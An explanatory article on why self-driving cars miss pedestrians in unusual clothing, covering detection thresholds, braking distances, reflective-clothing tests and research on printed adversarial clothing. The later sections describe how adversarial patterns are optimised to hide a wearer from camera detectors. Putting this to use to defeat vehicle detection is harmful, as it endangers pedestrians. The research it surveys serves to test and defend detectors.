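# How Unusual Clothing and Airborne Dust Confuse Self-Driving Cars, and What Lidar Can and Cannot Fix

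## How a self-driving car detects a pedestrian

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, based on data from external sensors: cameras, usually radar, and in many designs lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detecting pedestrians is one of the software's harder tasks because they are small, change shape with every step and may wear almost anything. Unusual clothing can make a person look unlike the people in the pictures the software learned from, and researchers have printed clothes with patterns computed to do this. Airborne dust weakens the sensors' signals and adds spurious ones before the software processes them.

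A self-driving car processes sensor data in several steps before it brakes. Later steps correct some errors and pass others on, so how much unusual clothing or dust matters depends on which errors get through.

### The sensors

A camera captures colour and fine detail, so it is the best of the sensors for identifying objects. A single image contains no distances, however, so software has to estimate them from geometry. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, that glare, darkness and bad weather also degrade the image.

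Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes, called returns. A return from a person 40 m away arrives about 270 billionths of a second after the pulse left. Thousands of returns together make a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that traces the surfaces around the car. Because lidar supplies its own light, it can do this by day or night. The strength of a return depends on the surface, including clothing, and fog, rain and dust weaken the pulse as it travels.

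Radar transmits radio waves about 4 mm long and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them. Darkness does not affect it, and bad weather affects it fairly little. But its picture is coarse. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* says, for example, that radar cannot distinguish an old tyre on the road from a living animal.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). Tesla dropped radar years ago and relies on cameras. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for driverless operation at scale. Its mileage gives that opinion some weight, but the post contains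 no figures on how its cars would perform without lidar.

### Detection and the confidence threshold

The detector is the software that marks objects in the sensor data. It is normally a neural network trained on many examples labelled by people. For each image or point cloud, it produces a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system then discards every box that scores below a threshold. Autoware, an open-source driving system, sets this threshold at 0.35 for its standard lidar detector and 0.2 for its camera-only one, according to its *Perception component reference implementation design*.

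Two errors are possible: a missed detection, where no box remains for a pedestrian who is there, and a false detection, where a box remains but there is no pedestrian. Researchers commonly count a detection as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule. The miss rate is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the total number of pedestrians.

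The threshold has a large effect on how many pedestrians a detector misses. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight camera detectors at four thresholds on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. These are the miss rates for two specialised pedestrian detectors, Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet, and one general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-X.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
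| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |

A threshold of zero would be best by this table alone, but it would also keep every low-scoring false detection of lamp posts, shadows and bins. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false detections a lower threshold lets through, using a general-purpose detector and road objects of all kinds. With a threshold tuned on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold reduced the misses to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A carmaker's detector, trained for its own cameras, would presumably do much better than this one, which was trained on everyday photographs. It would still face the same trade-off, because a single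 threshold determines both kinds of error.

Where to cut depends on what each error costs. Suppose that one miss is as bad as λ false detections, and that a box has probability *p* of being a real object. Keeping the box carries an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and discarding it an expected cost of λ*p*. The car should therefore keep the box whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is the rule that Taylor and colleagues propose. If a miss is only as bad as a false detection, the cut-off is 0.5. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.01. (A raw confidence score is not a probability, so the developers have to calibrate it first.)

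Setting λ very high for pedestrians has a drawback, because false detections can hurt people too. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, gave Popular Science the example of a foam cooler that falls off a truck on a busy highway. A car that brakes hard for it may cause a pile-up behind. Errors of the same kind also differ in severity. Feifel and colleagues argue that two boxes on the same pedestrian disturb a car less than a "ghost" detection in an empty road, and that missing a person in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car.

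### From detection to braking

A detector that handles each frame separately will flicker, finding a person in one frame and missing them in the next. The tracker smooths this out by linking detections across frames, giving each object an identity and estimating its velocity. Autoware's tracker outputs results ten times a second, and when one detector misses an object for a moment, the tracker keeps the object's track and moves it forward along the estimated path.

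This protection begins only once a track exists. In a 2025 version of Autoware, a pedestrian track needed three measurements by default before it counted as confident, and the tracker did not output tentative tracks. If one detector produces ten results a second, the third measurement comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 40 mph travels 3.6 m in that time.

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the surroundings. This can happen inside a single network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. Fusion can also happen later, after separate detectors have produced their own detections. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of these detections, so a lidar detection can start a track for a person the camera detector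 missed.

Adding sensors does not always improve detection. Autoware's documentation advises against using a main detector that needs both camera and lidar in places where camera data often drop out, because losing one input then impairs the detection that everything else depends on. The software also has an optional filter that deletes the main detector's boxes if they contain no lidar points from an obstacle. This helps remove false detections, but it can also remove real objects when the lidar is not working properly.

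The software next predicts where each tracked person or vehicle will go over the following seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into steering and braking. In Autoware, the planner receives a class and a probability of existence for each object. It also receives the lidar points of anything the car has to avoid, with no class attached, so a person the detector missed may still reach the planner as unclassified points. Autoware's *Perception component design* excludes smoke and vapour from what counts as an obstacle, so they should not reach the planner.

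Some developers do not separate these steps as clearly. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and called this a risk. The contrast is partly marketing, since Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that a large part of Waymo's own design resembles what Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe. Waymo does add a separate layer of software that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This layer can catch a bad plan, but Waymo does not explain what sensor information it has of its own, so it is unclear whether it could catch a plan that is reasonable except for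 an undetected pedestrian.

### Forty metres at 40 mph

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the road 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). The car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, then slows at a steady 7 m/s².

- Distance during the delay: 17.9 × 0.5 ≈ 9 m
- Braking distance: 17.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 23 m
- Total: about 32 m

That leaves roughly 8 m, which the car would cover in a little under half a second at its original speed. Any further delay in detection reduces this margin, and once the margin is gone, the speed of impact rises quickly with each additional delay.

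| Extra delay before braking | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | Car stops about 8 m short |
| 0.5 s | Impact at about 7 mph |
| 1.0 s | Impact at about 26 mph |
| 1.5 s | Impact at about 36 mph |

The assumptions are realistic for a dry road. Feifel and colleagues allow 0.4 seconds for processing in their braking formula. The British Highway Code, whose table Driving Theory 4 All reproduces, gives a braking distance of 24 m at 40 mph, which implies a deceleration of 6.7 m/s². On a slippery road, with the cautious friction value of 0.3 that Feifel and colleagues use, braking alone would take about 54 m and no detector could prevent the collision. Human drivers have even less room than the car because they react more slowly. In *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, the road-safety charity Brake puts the average driver's thinking time at 1.5 seconds, which gives a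 total stopping distance of about 51 m at 40 mph.

Tracking can compensate when a detector misses a pedestrian in an occasional frame, but it works poorly when the cause of the miss persists. YOLOv12-X missed 18.9% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25. If those misses fell at random from frame to frame, five in a row, or about half a second at ten frames a second, would happen about once in 4,000 encounters. Such runs are more common than that because a person who is hard to detect in one frame is wearing the same coat, in the same light and dust, a tenth of a second later.

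### Who is watching the road

In driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but a human must supervise and take over when it errs. In a driverless service such as Waymo's, which is Level 4, nobody in the car has to supervise or take over. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian with one sensor, an attentive human may still brake in a Level 2 car, but a driverless car has only its other sensors and software to fall back on.

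Automatic emergency braking is a narrower form of assistance that brakes just before a collision. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires it to work for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, which includes the 64 km/h of the example. The rule also limits false alarms. In one test, the car must not brake sharply as it approaches a steel plate on the road. The rule is due to apply to new cars from September 2029, but *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the US regulator proposed in late November 2026 to delay it until September 2031.

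Every automated system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which its developers built it. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) describe the problems they met when they moved Autoware from public roads to a dump truck on building sites. The ground was uneven, dust hung in the air, and the standard lidar detector had classes only for cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, not for excavators. A dust storm can also put a car outside its domain, even if the car stays on its route. Testers do not run the US braking tests when fog, smoke, ash or other particles affect visibility, so passing them is not evidence of how a car performs in dust.

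### Kinds of failure

A model-level failure is an error by one detector, while a system-level failure is an error in how the whole car drives. In the example, if the camera detector loses the pedestrian for 0.3 seconds and then recovers, the failure is only at model level and the car still stops in time. The car hits the person at 26 mph if the detector fails for a full second and no other sensor makes up for it. A high miss rate in a laboratory therefore does not translate directly into a collision rate. A car can also fail at system level with perfect detection, by predicting or planning badly.

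Detection errors also differ in their causes and remedies. Dust in the air, mud on a lens or a failing laser can degrade the signal. Possenti and colleagues explain that a broken or misaligned sensor is a fault under the safety standard ISO 26262, while dust that keeps a working sensor from detecting objects is a performance limit under a different standard, ISO 21448. In deliberate deception, the sensor works and the signal is clean, but someone has computed an adversarial pattern, one that pushes the detector towards a wrong answer, and put it where the camera will record it.

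A detector can fail on rare inputs that its training examples hardly covered, even without damage or deliberate interference. Popular Science describes a Tesla in driver-assistance mode that drove into a deer standing in the middle of the road, apparently without braking. Mitra thought the grey deer had too little contrast with the grey asphalt for the camera. He and William Riggs of the University of San Francisco both thought the network might have been trained on too few images of deer from that angle.

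Rarity does not fully explain which pedestrians detectors miss, though. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, averaged over their eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for pedestrians with their legs together than for people in mid-stride, who were more common in the images. That fits the idea that detectors do worst on what appeared least in their training data. But the miss rate was also 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent elbows, even though straight arms were three times as common.

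## Unusual clothing that confuses cameras by accident

Clothing that isn't designed to fool a detector can still make it miss a pedestrian, because a camera records only light and most of the light a pedestrian reflects comes off clothing. The clothes may hide the body's outline, disrupt the image's contrast or exposure, or be rare in the detector's training images. The best evidence comes from test tracks, where researchers drive cars towards dummies in different outfits. Those cars had automatic emergency braking and a human driver, so the tests did not measure how driverless cars perform.

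### Outline, exposure and rarity

A person in street clothes has a familiar shape, with a head above shoulders, two arms, and two legs that move apart and together with each step. A poncho merges the arms with the torso, a long robe hides the legs, and an inflatable costume changes the whole outline. Someone carrying a mattress may show little more than feet and fingers.

Cars and street furniture also hide parts of the body, and their effect on detectors has been measured. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight camera detectors on pedestrians whose joints were visible and pedestrians whose joints were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and noses. By analogy, a floor-length robe should cause more missed detections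 than a mask. The analogy is loose, because a robe hides the legs but leaves an outline of the lower body visible, whereas a parked car hides that too.

Exposure matters mostly at night. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image. Black cloth reflects so little of the headlights that it merges with the dark road behind it. Reflective strips send the light back towards the car and look far brighter than the cloth around them. If the camera shortens its exposure to suit the strips, the cloth turns black. If it lengthens the exposure to bring out the cloth, the strips spread into glare. (The same strips also affect a lidar's laser pulses, in a different way.)

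Training adjusts a detector to reduce its average error over all the labelled images, so clothes that hardly ever appear have very little influence on what it learns. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears a costume and the detector misses every one of them, its overall miss rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, too little for developers to notice in a benchmark score. Even a test set as large as the one Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, with 194,909 pedestrians, would contain only about 19 such people. Although costumes are rare over a year, they are common among children on the evening of 31 October.

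### Reflective strips on the test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran the best-known test of clothing. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes the test, which used three 2023 small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar.

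The cars approached a crosswalk at night at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of them, from the near side of the road or from the far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

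Street lighting at the crosswalk was set to 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US government recommends 20. With two crossing directions, that made 24 combinations on low beams. Kidd and Spivey added two more on high beams, with the dummy in black and no street lighting. They made up to three runs of each combination, but skipped the third if the car hardly slowed in both of the first two or nearly stopped in both.

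The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in 2% of its 53 (one collision). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction on low beams, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
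| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

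With high beams on and the dummy dressed in black on an unlit road, the Honda slowed by 40%, the Mazda by 68% and the Subaru by 100%.

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. The Mazda did slow for a dummy in plain black clothing at every light level, cutting its speed by 84% at 20 lux. The Honda slowed for black clothing only under street lighting, by 9% or 39% depending on the light level, so the strips made its response worse there but made no difference on an unlit road.

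For the other outfits, brighter was not consistently better or worse. The Mazda did better with the jacket in the dark but worse with it at 20 lux. The Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. Each figure is an average of at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. I would not read much into the smaller differences, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the zeros for two cars at three light levels.

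The collision percentages come from night tests in which the dummy always walked into the car's path and no driver intervened, so they are not crash rates for real roads. Braking also makes a collision less severe even when it doesn't prevent one. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the Honda's 62% reduction in speed for white clothing removed about 86% of the energy.

### Why strips might make detection worse

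People can recognise a walking figure from a few points of light on its joints, which is why safety clothing has strips there. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking software may have treated the strips on black cloth as a "segmented form" rather than a complete person, but they say the cause is unclear. Poor exposure could produce the same effect by leaving only bright bars in the image.

Rarity may have contributed too. In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly around them. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night test, one grade below the Forester's "superior", and still failed to respond to strips. (IIHS had not rated the CX-5.)

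Radar was not enough to prevent failure. Two of the three systems had it, so at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the strips must have had it. The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that equipment already on sale in 2023 can solve the problem.

Both carmakers responded to the findings in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with particular attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would closely analyse what it called "non-standard" testing. Neither company disputed or explained the results in its statement.

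Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep advising people to wear reflective strips at night, because the strips help drivers notice them. The institute's earlier research found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Someone who gave up reflective clothing to suit the braking software would therefore be harder for drivers to notice and gain very little. This argument does not apply to driverless cars, because they have no human driver to notice the strips.

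### Real high-visibility workwear

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, not on black. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the bright cloth would keep the human outline intact for the software. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, partly answers this question. AAA dressed an adult dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, meeting the US ANSI Class 3 standard. It tested four cars at 40 km/h, with five runs for each outfit by day and five by night. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The driver released the accelerator after a warning but did not brake.

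| Car | Collisions avoided at night, standard clothing | Collisions avoided at night, high-visibility clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In total, the cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions with standard clothing and 13 of 20 with workwear. But the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with workwear, while it responded in three of five with standard clothing. If clothing had no effect on the Accord and the three responses fell at random among its ten night runs, there would be a one in twelve chance of all three being in the standard-clothing runs. That is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger alongside a separate test in which the CR-V, another Honda, did not respond to reflective clothing.

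In daylight, the workwear did not worsen the performance of any of the four cars. The Accord stopped in all ten of its daytime runs and started braking at about the same distance for both outfits. This suggests that the rarity of workwear is not the main explanation for the Accord's results at night, since software that had never been trained to recognize workwear should have had trouble in daylight too. Headlights shining on the reflective material seem a more likely cause, perhaps made worse by the car's generally poor performance at night. Settling the question would require repeating the night runs with the same fluorescent clothes but no reflective material.

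An outfit can cause a collision by delaying braking slightly, even if the car still detects the wearer. In one night run with standard clothing, the Accord began braking 8.9 m from the dummy and stopped 1.1 m short. In another, it began braking at 5.9 m and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car covers that 3 m difference in about a quarter of a second.

Night performance has improved a great deal since the 2019 versions of the same four models. When AAA tested those versions at night, with the dummy in standard clothing, none warned, braked or avoided the dummy in any of 16 runs.

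### What a car manual lists

Carmakers themselves warn that clothing can defeat their systems. CarAdvice's *AEB*, an article on an Australian motoring site, reproduces a list from a Toyota owner's manual of pedestrians whom the car's radar and camera might not detect. Several entries concern the outline of the body:

- people in oversized clothing, such as a raincoat, that obscures their silhouette
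- people with large baggage or an umbrella that hides part of the body
- people who are bending forward or squatting
- groups of people standing extremely close together

The manual also lists people in the dark, people in white who look extremely bright, and people whose clothes nearly match the colour or brightness of their surroundings. It includes anyone shorter than 1 m or taller than 2 m as well. Most three-year-olds are below the lower limit, and a tall costume could put an adult above the upper one.

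A list like this doesn't show how often the system fails. A carmaker has a legal reason to include every doubtful case, and CarAdvice notes that most brands publish something similar. Newer cars may also do better than the manual suggests. In AAA's tests, the 2025 Camry avoided the dummy in all 20 of its runs, although AAA did not try a raincoat or an umbrella.

Some independent evidence supports the warning about short people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes tests of a detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pairs of pedestrians in similar clothes. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on children. Simulated children are only a rough guide to real ones, but the result suggests that children may be harder to detect than adults even before a costume has any effect.

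### Costumes and driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars have been working on how to handle costumes for more than a decade. Fortune (2015) reported that Google, whose project later became Waymo, had children stand around parked cars at its headquarters to give the sensors and software extra practice. Google wanted the cars to recognise children, "costumed or not", and to drive more cautiously near them.

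In a Halloween post, Waymo (2019) described an encounter with people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner. The company says its system recognises that something strange is going on and the car proceeds more cautiously. This design is sensible because the car can slow down for something unfamiliar without identifying it as a person in a costume. Lidar can help detect such an object even when the camera detector has no suitable class for it.

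This kind of caution has limits because the software still has to predict where the figure will go, and a person mistaken for a fixed object might step into the road. Waymo also said that its cars drive more conservatively around children, but this helps a costumed child only if the software recognizes the figure as a child. The post gives no detection rates or distances. Waymo also promised riders that its trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, so the company was still relying partly on people in 2019.

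No operator appears to have published a controlled costume test of a driverless car. Such a test would not be hard to design. The same dummy could cross the same road in ordinary clothes and in several costumes, by day and by night, and testers could record when the car detected it and when it braked. The IIHS and AAA results cannot replace such a test, because a robotaxi has several lidars, many cameras and its own software, and may fail on different or fewer kinds of clothing.

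More recently, Waymo (2026) introduced a "World Model" that generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes its cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Most simulators in the industry learn only from the developer's own driving data, so they have the same gaps as the detector. Waymo's is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which presumably contain many more costumes than a fleet's recordings.

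This could help a good deal with the rarity of such costumes, since engineers can generate as many examples as they want, but how much it helps depends on how accurate the artificial data are. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well. If the simulated laser returns from an inflatable nylon suit differ from real ones, a car could pass the simulation and still have trouble on the street. Waymo has not said how often its cars pass the T-rex test, or whether it has compared the simulated costume with a real one.

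## Printed clothing designed to hide a person from a camera

A costume can be hard to detect because few people in the training images dressed that way. Designers of adversarial clothing instead use a detector to compute a pattern whose colours push the score for "person" below the confidence threshold. In trials from 2025 and 2026, the best of these clothes hid their wearers from research detectors in more than 80% of video frames. But none of the trials used a production car's own detector, and the clothes often worked much less well on detectors unlike the one used to design them.

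### How a pattern lowers the score

A detector turns pixel colours into a confidence score through a long series of calculations. Anyone with a copy of the detector can work backwards through them to find whether making each point on a shirt slightly darker or redder would raise or lower the score. Each change has a tiny effect, but a shirt covers many pixels, and changes that all lower the score add up. The resulting pattern need not resemble anything. Once the score falls below the threshold, the detector no longer reports the person.

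Busy colours alone rarely hide a person from a detector. In *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), the detector YOLOv5 missed a simulated person 12.8% of the time when the person wore random camouflage, and 97.5% of the time when the camouflage was computed to fool YOLOv5.

According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), adversarial patterns also tend to produce unusually strong responses inside the network. These responses may outweigh the evidence from the head and legs, which the pattern does not change. Some defences try to detect a pattern by checking for these strong responses.

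### Designing for every angle and fold

A pattern that works in one photograph usually fails when the wearer turns or the light changes. Designers therefore look for the pattern that causes the largest average error over many images and conditions:

maximise over *P*: E[*L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *P*, *t*)))] − λ*R*(*P*)

- *P* is the pattern, the only thing the designer can change.
- *x* is an image or simulated scene with a person in it.
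- *t* is one set of conditions: viewing angle, size in the image, light and the folding of the cloth.
- *A* draws the pattern on the person under those conditions.
- *f* is the detector, and *L* measures its error, for example as one minus its confidence in the box that best fits the person.
- E is the average over many values of *x* and *t*.
- *R* is a penalty for patterns that would not survive printing, such as fine pixel noise, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

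*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula with the signs reversed. Averaging over conditions is called expectation over transformations. No computer can try every condition, so the software draws a random batch of scenes, measures the average error, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats.

Accounting for each kind of variation makes the pattern more effective. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) placed simulated pedestrians in street scenes rebuilt from real driving data. Their full method hid the pedestrians from the object detector YOLOv5 85% of the time. The figure fell to 60% when they designed the pattern without body movement, to 62% without the rebuilt scenes, and to 71% without realistic lighting.

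Two patterns can hide a person equally often on average but differ in how much they affect a car. One might hide someone in nine out of ten frames of every video, and another in every frame of nine videos out of ten. With the first, a detector running ten times a second still finds the person about once a second, which may be enough for the car to react. Recent designers therefore add a term for consistency over time, which puts more weight on the frames where the detector is most confident or penalises cases where it suddenly finds the person again.

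### From flat patches to whole outfits

In 2017 Brown and colleagues showed that a printed patch could cause errors in image-recognition software. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a flat patch that hid the person holding it from a detector, as long as the patch faced the camera. In 2020 Xu and colleagues made a T-shirt, and they simulated how fabric bends and wrinkles when designing it.

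In 2022, Hu and colleagues covered a whole garment with a repeating pattern so that part of the pattern would face the camera from any side. In 2023, they used a three-dimensional model of a clothed body to design a pattern that looked more like ordinary camouflage.

Folds and shadows remained a problem because the parts of a pattern depend on one another. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that damage to one small part could stop the whole pattern from working. They reduced this dependence by erasing random blocks of the pattern during design, so that the remaining blocks had to work without them.

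Much of the progress seems to come from covering more of the body. *AdvTiles* repeated the 2019 patch over a simulated outfit, which raised its success rate against YOLOv5 from 12.6% to 62.1%. The same change raised the rate for T-SEA, a 2023 patch, from 41.2% to 94.6%, close to the 97.5% of the *AdvTiles* design. That design mainly adds a more natural look, since it resembles military camouflage.

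### AdvTiles: camouflage for all sides

AdvTiles camouflage is made of small tiles, and software chooses both the shapes on each tile and how the tiles are arranged. Wang and colleagues designed it this way so that the pattern would still work when folds or obstacles hide part of it.

The camouflage had a reported average success rate of 86.2% across ten detectors, including several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Results varied when the designer did not know the target detector. Camouflage designed on YOLOv8 succeeded 97.2% of the time against the FCOS detector, but 75.8% against YOLOv5 and 63.2% against YOLO26, a 2026 version.

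Distance also made a large difference. These are the shares of simulated images in which the detector missed the person:

| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.6 |

The last column is the best measure of what the computed pattern contributes, because the detector also misses more people in random camouflage as they get smaller in the image. At 9 m the contribution is little more than a third of that at 3 m. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the 40 mph example, a car can stop within 9 m only if it is going about 18 mph or slower. But the images were just 416 pixels wide. A sharper camera would record more of the pattern at the same distance, so the decline might begin further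 away.

The researchers also had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The success rate was above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper's main text does not give the distances, the number of wearers or the number of images for these trials, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises.

### Clothing that works while the wearer walks

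Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed a shirt, trousers and hat to hide a walking person throughout a video in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025). They designed the outfit against a known detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, and tested it on four others. The table shows the average share of frames in which each detector failed to find the wearer.

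| Detector | Simulation | Real clothes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 (used for the design) | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

In simulation, the outfit transferred almost perfectly. With real clothes, its effectiveness fell by 8.5 points on YOLOv3 and by 28 points on Deformable DETR, which has a very different design. Good transfer in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how real clothes will perform.

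The trial with the full outfit consisted of 48 videos, half indoors and half outdoors, each about three seconds long. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every frame of 19 videos (39.6%). This outfit was optimised for whole sequences. An outfit designed frame by frame hid the wearer in 71.3% of frames, but throughout the whole video in only 4.2% of cases.

Removing the hat also lowered the success rate with real clothes from 86.2% to 61.7% of frames, perhaps because the head is a strong cue that a person is present. When the researchers left realistic cloth movement out of the design process, the rate fell to 56.6%.

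This test applies more to surveillance cameras than to cars. The camera was 2.5 to 3 m above the ground and pointed steeply down at a person who started 3 m away. A car's camera is lower and sees pedestrians almost horizontally. In simulation, the outfit was least effective at 40 degrees, the shallowest angle tested, but it still succeeded in 87.2% of frames.

### Patches that transfer between detectors

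Someone who wanted to hide from a particular car would probably not have a copy of its detector, so they would have to design the pattern on a different detector and hope it also worked on the car's. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to make this more likely by attacking several steps of detection together. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers the confidence score, shifts the detection box away from the person and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes.

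The researchers used eight detectors: seven from the YOLO family and Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage design from 2015. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed and false detections, and set the score without a patch at 100. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the patch lowered the score below 45 for every combination of the detector used to design it and the detector it was tested on. When the same detector was used for both, the score was 6.95 for YOLOv9 and 28.40 for Faster R-CNN.

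The physical trial was much less demanding. Volunteers wore the printed patch in places such as offices and corridors, and the researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of three angles and three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 m). They describe the success rates as high but show them only in a chart. A car needs about 1.5 m to stop from 5 mph, so hiding someone that close would rarely affect whether a car at normal speed hits them.

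### Tests in driving scenes

The tests in MotionPatch come closest to what a car's camera records. Wang and colleagues rebuilt scenes from three collections of driving data, including Waymo's, and added pedestrians who walk, run and disappear behind obstacles. The pattern succeeded 72.9% of the time on average across three detectors that its designers knew. In the same scenes, 14 earlier methods averaged 19 to 44%.

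This comparison deserves some caution because developers of a new attack have an interest in beating the old ones. It still shows how much a success rate depends on the test. AdvReal, one of the earlier methods, succeeded 72.5% of the time against YOLOv5 in the *AdvTiles* tests but only 32.0% in the Waymo scenes, although largely the same researchers ran both sets of tests.

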